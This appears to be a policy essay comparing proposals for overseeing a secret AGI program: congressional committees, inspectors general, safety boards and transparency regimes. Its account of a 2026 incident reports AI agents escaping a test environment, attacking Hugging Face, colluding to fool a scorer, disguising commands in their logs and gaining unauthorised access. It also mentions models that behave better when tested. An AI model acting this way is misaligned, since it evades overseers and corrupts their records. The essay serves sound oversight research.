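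He thinks they would still tell the White House. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already shared the secret would see the whistleblower as a traitor. A small group of executives and officials would then read the safety reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

Some faults leave an AI system open to correction, while others lead it to hide them from the people who could fix them. Kokotajlo expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few hidden faults. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, one such fault could be enough for a catastrophe. He also objects on ethical grounds that even if the system obeyed its makers perfectly, that small group would hold unprecedented power.

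He used to oppose openness because he thought news of progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes that rivals are racing about as hard as they can and that China's government will find out anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps Americans uninformed. He would publish what the systems can do and let outside scientists criticize the safety arguments, but would keep the weights from terrorists.

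The estimate that the public would be three to nine months behind the program is a guess, but if it's right, cleared members of Congress would have an advantage. Accurate quarterly briefings would keep them at most about three months behind, which is the public's best case. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about eightfold in nine months, so members would know much more than voters, though still too late to influence many decisions.

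Other parts of the argument are weaker. Kokotajlo says the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that its makers trust, and he gives rough percentages for each outcome. But he lists six types and gives percentages for seven, and the percentages add up to 95, so readers can take little from them beyond his general pessimism. He also doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval. That's about right for a program that a company pays for, but too strong for one that needs appropriations, since Congress could refuse the money.

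Readers of the AI Futures Project essay disagreed about whether companies would lose much by being open. One argued that American companies spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union did, so published results would point competitors toward promising research and help them attract investment. Another replied that a rule binding every company could still improve safety overall, depending on whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind, which nobody has measured.

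A third reader doubted that secrecy would hide much, because everyone knows which problems remain, such as memory and longer tasks. One defender of the essay replied that people in the industry may know what is happening, but the public can dismiss it as hype without a credible source. The telephone program supports this reply, since Congress acted only after Snowden's documents confirmed what a newspaper had reported years earlier.

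The AI Futures Project has since gone further, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft is enough to require a government project. In his view, no private company could withstand a foreign intelligence service that made stealing the weights its top priority. If the weights were stolen, safety precautions in America would be pointless, because the thieves could run the same model without them.

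He also argues that a government would be a safer owner. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, while democracies long ago settled that elected governments should control the strongest weapons. He calls this a "Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century writer who trusted long-lasting institutions. "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years", he said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He says the AI companies' own governance, by contrast, collapsed the first time it was tested. He probably meant OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

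Aschenbrenner's premise about security is partly right. The government has far more experience guarding secrets than any AI company, but it also lost the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet spies and a large collection of NSA files to Snowden. When Dwarkesh Patel asked why anyone should expect a nationalized project to be secure, Aschenbrenner answered that only the government does this kind of work. This supports using government guards, which a private project could have too. He said that, at the very least, intelligence agencies would need to run security for the laboratories. Stopping theft may not be enough to keep a lead, since *America's Superintelligence Project* describes Chinese laboratories as "genuine contenders, even absent espionage".

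Aschenbrenner's claim about 200 years of checks and balances is harder to assess. Dwarkesh Patel objected that American institutions had nearly broken several times and that most countries have fared much worse. Secrecy is a more specific problem. Courts and Congress did eventually restrain the telephone program, but mostly after the public learned of it. The institutions Aschenbrenner trusts include open courts, a free press and elections, and a secret program would withhold the information they all need to act.

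Some of those institutions have weakened since he wrote in June 2024. Trump has fired many inspectors general (IGs). Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* reports that Cheryl Mason, the Trump-appointed IG for Veterans Affairs, won election to lead the council of IGs. The newsletter calls the view that Trump has brought IGs under his control largely but not entirely correct, and holds Congress responsible for much of that control.

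Existing checks may not work on AGI even if they have held so far. A president who wants to break the law now needs help from many people, including soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. In a footnote, Situational Awareness points out that a chief executive attempting a coup wouldn't need help from the company's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with the same system wouldn't need many people's help either. Aschenbrenner proposes programming AI systems to follow the Constitution, much as generals must refuse unlawful orders.

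Training an AGI to follow the Constitution would be difficult, and verifying that it does would be harder for an overseer. In a podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Deeks described an experiment by Lisa Shay and others, who asked 52 programmers to write software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third worked from detailed specifications. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drivers. The Constitution is much vaguer than a speed limit, and the people who controlled the training would choose between its possible readings.

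A reply on the forum LessWrong, in *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, argues against the comparison with nuclear weapons because a ruler can't use bombs to build the society he wants, but an obedient superintelligence could build it for him. The reply adds that "the government" is a collection of individuals with their own incentives.

Aschenbrenner is more persuasive when he compares governments with companies, since a chief executive who commands superintelligence would face even fewer checks than a president. Dwarkesh Patel worried about either a government or a company having a long lead, and preferred several competing companies if progress turned out to be slower. Aschenbrenner concedes that he isn't confident a government project would handle safety well, and that hardly anyone has worked out how its checks and balances would operate. He also says the project should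 not be hidden from Congress as the Manhattan Project was, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. His argument supports government control of AGI much more than it supports hiding the program from the public.

### Which of these problems private laboratories share

A private laboratory with no classified work would also have the inner black box, the rapid progress and the shrinking staff. Kokotajlo's estimate of the announcement gap was for companies. Company leaders could also use a powerful system against people trying to regulate them, and company oversight bodies have much weaker legal powers than an inspector general. No law gives the intelligence committees a general right to see a company's safety tests.

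Classification also makes it harder for outsiders to discover problems. An engineer who takes a company's internal research to a reporter risks being fired and sued, but one who takes classified information risks prison. Once a company sells access to a model, outside researchers can test it, customers can notice problems, and reporters, rival companies and former employees can argue about it openly. A secret government program might never release a model, which would leave outsiders with nothing to test and little to discuss.

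A government AGI project run through contractors could combine the oversight problems of government and private projects. Faiza Patel notes that Deeks expects companies may misstate how reliable their systems are or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government. Overseers with security clearances could then see classified material but still face a contractor's claim that other information is a trade secret.

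### What would be easier to check

An AGI program would also leave better evidence than most earlier secret programs. The lawmakers who heard about Stellar Wind could not take notes, and the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes. A computer can log every instruction people give a model, every answer it produces and every change to its training. Investigators could use those logs to find out who ordered a risky experiment and what the system did. This would work only if the program kept complete logs, its managers could not alter them, and an inspector general could read them without asking the managers for copies.

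Auditors with a copy of a model could also repeat tests, giving it the same task a thousand times and then changing one detail. Nobody could rerun a CIA interrogation to see whether a prisoner would have talked without waterboarding. Repeat testing partly answers Deeks's comparison with the treasury secretary, who would remember yesterday's hearing and prepare for the next one. Auditors could use a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the weights to check whether the version they tested was the one in use. But a capable system might recognize a test and behave better than usual, and Kokotajlo's worry about hidden faults applies to auditors as much as to developers.

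AI could also do much of the reading. Senate staff needed almost four years to study the CIA's detention program. A committee with a good AI tool could search millions of pages much faster, compare them with past testimony and flag contradictions for a person to check. Rozenshtein told the Virginia panel that AI could be a "lawyer's best friend". But if the committee borrowed its tool from the program under review, the tool might have the same faults as the program's system. A weaker tool from another developer would avoid that problem, but it might miss what a stronger system had hidden.

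## Proposals that combine cleared access with publication

Overseers could use complete logs and repeatable tests only if they had access to them, and the public would benefit only if the overseers could publish their findings. Recent proposals for an AGI project aim to provide access, allow publication, or both. They differ in who gets access, how early, and whether those people can stop the work.

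### A joint committee on AGI

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh proposes a small joint select committee of the best-informed members of both chambers. The committee would investigate how close AI is to rapidly improving itself, what the companies are doing and how the country should prepare. It could hold hearings, subpoena company leaders even for confidential information, and hire staff who specialize in AGI. Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety research center Constellation, thinks the existing commerce and science committees are too large and overburdened for the job.

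Marsh is mainly thinking of private companies. To oversee a secret government program, his committee would also need a legal right to hear about it. A catch-all rule from 2022 bars certain agencies from spending money on a secret program until they have briefed the four party leaders, and Congress could extend it to require briefing the new committee and its staff as well. Members would then learn about a program early and have the expert help that Rockefeller lacked in 2003. Marsh does not give the committee the power to halt a program or a rule for publishing secrets, so it would need the rest of Congress for both.

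He suggests that the committee might last only two years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lasted three decades and came to promote the technology it oversaw. A two-year committee would have less time to grow attached to a program, but the program could outlast it.

Security officials would object that every additional member or aide with access could leak secrets. Senator Johnson's 1949 remark about the hydrogen bomb leaked the project's existence, but not how to build the weapon. A committee could not leak the model weights or training code if it never received them.

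### A special inspector general and a board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 paper on a centralized AGI project contains the most detailed proposal. She thinks ordinary inspectors general and GAO would be a useful foundation but would lack the technical depth to test the project's safety work. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, with staff from independent groups such as METR. Congress has created special inspectors general before, for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. She also points to the Pentagon inspector general's semiannual reports, which go to Congress and then to the public within 60 days. The public versions leave out material that would threaten national security.

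Regular publication can help an inspector general challenge classification. John Sopko, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, published a report every quarter. In January 2015 the American-led command in Kabul classified figures on the Afghan forces that he had been publishing for years. He objected in his next report, and the command released most of the figures within days. But the president can fire an inspector general, as President Trump did to Sopko in January 2025.

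Her scheme gives the power to stop work to a separate civilian board of technical experts. The board would have the same access to data centers, staff and information as contractors on the site. Before each major step, the project's technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. She lists four steps that would need the board's approval by a supermajority:

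1. starting the main training run of a new model
2. moving from that run to the further training that shapes the model's behavior
3. letting staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
4. giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

Nuclear regulators can set a numerical standard for such arguments: a reactor's designers must show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI system, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that convincing safety cases may not be possible in time. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause in that case.

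Technical staff would report to the board and the auditors about every quarter. They would also report whenever the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods, grew by a set multiple, or when a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. These triggers address the risk that important decisions will fall between briefings. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, a government message system that in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

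Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer halts would need more senior approval. A spy could use that right to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes this risk and offers an alternative, in which staff could only request a halt and the auditors would have to answer quickly. That would protect the project from sabotage, but it would work only if the danger that prompted the request left time for an answer.

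The board's independence is a bigger problem. She models it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and expertise in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, while the AGI board's decisions would be binding. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire members who voted no. If the law required the board to publish its votes, the public could at least see that the fired members had voted no.

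### Direct access to the researchers

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Gladstone AI recommends that the overseers of a national project talk to the technical researchers "directly and constantly". Dozens of people in government and in AI companies privately told Gladstone AI that some companies use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. It also recommends protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. The Senate committee that studied the CIA's prisons waited years for cables that contradicted the agency's briefings. Regular conversations with the officers who wrote the cables might have revealed the contradictions sooner.

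Gladstone also wants several people to approve major decisions independently, as in the nuclear chain of command, but it doesn't specify how many people or which decisions. If a model became persuasive enough to manipulate its users, no team member would be allowed to question it alone. The project would also need a way to halt at signs of a serious security breach, an uncontrollable model or failing oversight. Gladstone wants these rules in place before the project needs them, because a small group could otherwise take control first.

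The proposal acknowledges the main objections, which are that checks take time and that information about major decisions has to stay within a small group to prevent leaks. Its answer draws on nuclear command, where some military commanders have had limited authority to launch without waiting for the president. An AGI project could likewise decide in advance which urgent decisions a few people may make and which must go to someone more accountable to voters. This would help only with decisions that the planners had foreseen.

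Gladstone recommends "no-year" funding, which doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year. This would weaken oversight, and Gladstone concedes that Congress would lose some power over the budget. Gladstone also expects private investors to pay for much of the project. Both no-year funding and private investment would leave Congress with less money to withhold.

Gladstone argues that the United States should publicly commit to as much transparency and oversight as it can, because allies would trust an accountable project more than a Chinese one. Gladstone doesn't specify what the project should publish. It released its own report with sensitive passages blacked out and the length of the redactions randomized, which is a modest example of partial publication.

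### Four degrees of openness

The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan, AI 2040, goes furthest toward publication. Its preferred course is for the United States and China to agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. The plan compares four ways of handling the research and, for three of them, gives a guess at how much of the progress in algorithms for building AI would leak.

| Regime | Who can see the research | What leaves the research site | Estimated share of progress that leaks |
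|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nearly all code, experiments and documents, but not the weights or some of the data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors from both countries | Reports redacted by both governments, finished models, and the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send out information | Finished models, which go to other secure data centers | 14% |
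| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No new methods | No estimate |

The planners call these numbers very rough, say they are not security experts, and do not give a time period for the leaks. They expect even the strictest regime to leak about a seventh of its progress. By their guesses, moving from filtered to total transparency would increase leakage by 20 percentage points, and locking the researchers in would reduce it by 33.

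Under total transparency, members of the public could buy computing time in the research data centers and run experiments on unfinished models. To protect the weights, the centers would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. A thief could still steal a one-terabyte file, but sending it out would take about 12 days and everyone could see the data.

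The planners prefer this regime mainly because they expect it to improve decisions. If only the companies and a few officials could see the research, the officials would depend on experts who work for the companies they regulate. Outside scientists could find mistakes in a published safety case. The planners also think openness would make it harder for a company or government to abuse its power, for instance by training a model to be secretly loyal to its owner.

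They also think openness would reduce the incentive to race. Many researchers value being able to read an AI system's reasoning, but a company might give that up for a more capable design. If competitors could copy the design immediately, the company would gain little by doing so.

The obvious security objection is that the United States would give its methods to China and to any hidden project. The planners reply that they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects, that preventing methods from leaking is extremely difficult anyway, and that the agreement would limit the development of new methods. Much of this reply depends on the agreement, which a country building AGI in secret would not have. If it published its methods, it would give them to China and get nothing back. The closest fit for such a program is filtered transparency with only American auditors, who would publish redacted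 reports.

The planners concede another cost. If companies had to publish everything, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports total transparency because of her experience assessing AI companies with restricted access. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she describes preparing METR's report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. METR had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. In METR's first exercise inside a company, one employee kept the findings from his manager for three weeks. A friend of hers compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints. But she expects companies and the government to resist total transparency,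 and thinks outside auditing is more likely.

### A trial of outside review

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected, and learned only on July 20 that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Until then, even an honest OpenAI executive could not have told an overseer that the company's agents were behind the attack.

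OpenAI (2026) announced on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, would assess what the agents had done. The reviewers published their findings four weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's own report. The three people who did the work, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), set out their terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

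They spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of a model for the analysis. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Those questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would help.

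OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information except the basic terms of the review. In return, the reviewers could state whether it had removed anything important. They reported no important removals except those they marked in the text, such as some details of how the main model was trained.

The review changed what the public knew about the attack's scale and motive. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that investigators had believed one or two agents were responsible. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal the test answers, as press accounts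 had said.

The agents had also tampered with the records. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had disguised, apparently as small trials. An overseer of an AGI program therefore could not assume that the program's logs were accurate, even if no manager had altered them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covered matters outside the reviewers' remit, including the failure of the company's monitoring. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the report and noted that agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. A critic complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that OpenAI, unlike the reviewers, had quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. Forlini noted that OpenAI had also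 left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

The reviewers had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A committee that used a secret program's own model to review that program's records would run the same risk.

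A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested legislation if companies refused. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyze the training data.

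A review like this of a secret AGI program would let outsiders see how its strongest systems behave, but a published account could teach others how to attack computers. The OpenAI case suggests that investigators can describe an incident's scale, cause and cover-up while the company removes sensitive details. It is less reassuring that the company controls those removals. The review also began only after a victim had announced the attack, and a victim of a secret program might never learn who was responsible.

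### What a program could publish at little cost

A secret program could publish several things without revealing its weights or methods.

Disclosing that the program exists may harm security less than disclosing anything else about it. Everyone Gladstone consulted, including intelligence and energy specialists, agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much power to hide from adversaries. China might see a huge data center without knowing what the government was doing there, so it would still learn something from an announcement, though less than American voters would.

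Publishing a total budget would reveal little more. An AGI program could release its yearly total, as the government does for the National Intelligence Program, along with the share it spends on safety. Together, these figures would show whether safety work was shrinking as the project grew.

Test results are more sensitive, because a rival could use them to compare its progress with the American program's. The program could announce its danger thresholds in advance and report only whether a model had crossed them, or it could release scores after a delay. Either approach would give voters less information than letting outsiders use the model, as AI 2040 notes, but more than an assurance that tests had taken place.

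The program could publish the argument of its safety case, the level of risk it had accepted and the kinds of evidence it used. Training details could go in a classified annex, much as GAO keeps weapon designs out of its public assessments. Outside scientists could then point out weak assumptions even if they could not check every measurement.

Publishing dissenting opinions, as the Privacy Board did with two, would show readers that insiders disagreed. Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent process, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would send a safety objection to three experts outside the objector's chain of command and allow an appeal. The program could publish an unclassified summary of each objection and the panel's answer. If the team were small, the panel would have to word the summary so that it did not identify the objector.

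The program should not decide alone what to remove from these documents. At a minimum, its auditors could publish a statement, like the one METR and Redwood made, on whether anything important was missing. Congress could also let the joint committee settle disputes.

### The proposals compared

The table evaluates each proposal against the four purposes of disclosure and five documented failures, assuming Congress adopted the proposal as its supporters describe it.

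| Purpose or failure | Joint committee | Special inspector general and board | Gladstone's controls | Total research transparency | Outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing wrongdoing | Can subpoena records once it knows of the program | Auditors work inside the project | Researchers have a duty to report | Anyone can search the research records | Investigate only incidents already noticed |
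| Checking technical claims | Has specialist staff but few outside critics | Experts judge each safety case | Overseers can question researchers | Any scientist can repeat the experiments | Experts read raw records within agreed limits |
| Forcing correction | Needs both chambers to cut funding | Board can refuse the next step | Project can halt, but the rules are unwritten | Relies on courts, public pressure and the agreement with China | Can only publish |
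| Obtaining consent | Only through open hearings | Partly, through redacted reports | Public promise of oversight, with no list of what to publish | Voters can see most of the research | Partly, after the event |
| Late notice | Avoidable if the law bars spending before notice | New abilities and larger training runs trigger reports | Constant contact with researchers | Almost immediate publication | Arrive after the harm |
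| No staff | Has its own AGI specialists | Has technical auditors | Has an oversight team of unstated size | Outside scientists do much of the work | Three people did the 2026 review |
| Blocked inquiries | Subpoenas are hard to enforce against officials | Depends on whether Congress lets an agency head block audits | Overseers can go around project leaders | Little left to block | Host can limit the questions and remove text |
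| Dismissals | President cannot fire members | President can fire the inspector general and probably the board | No stated protection for overseers | President cannot fire the public | Host can decline to invite them |
| Misleading briefings | Staff can test claims, but much information comes from the program | Auditors compare claims with records | Researchers can contradict their leaders | Outsiders compare claims with records | Corrected the public account in 2026 |
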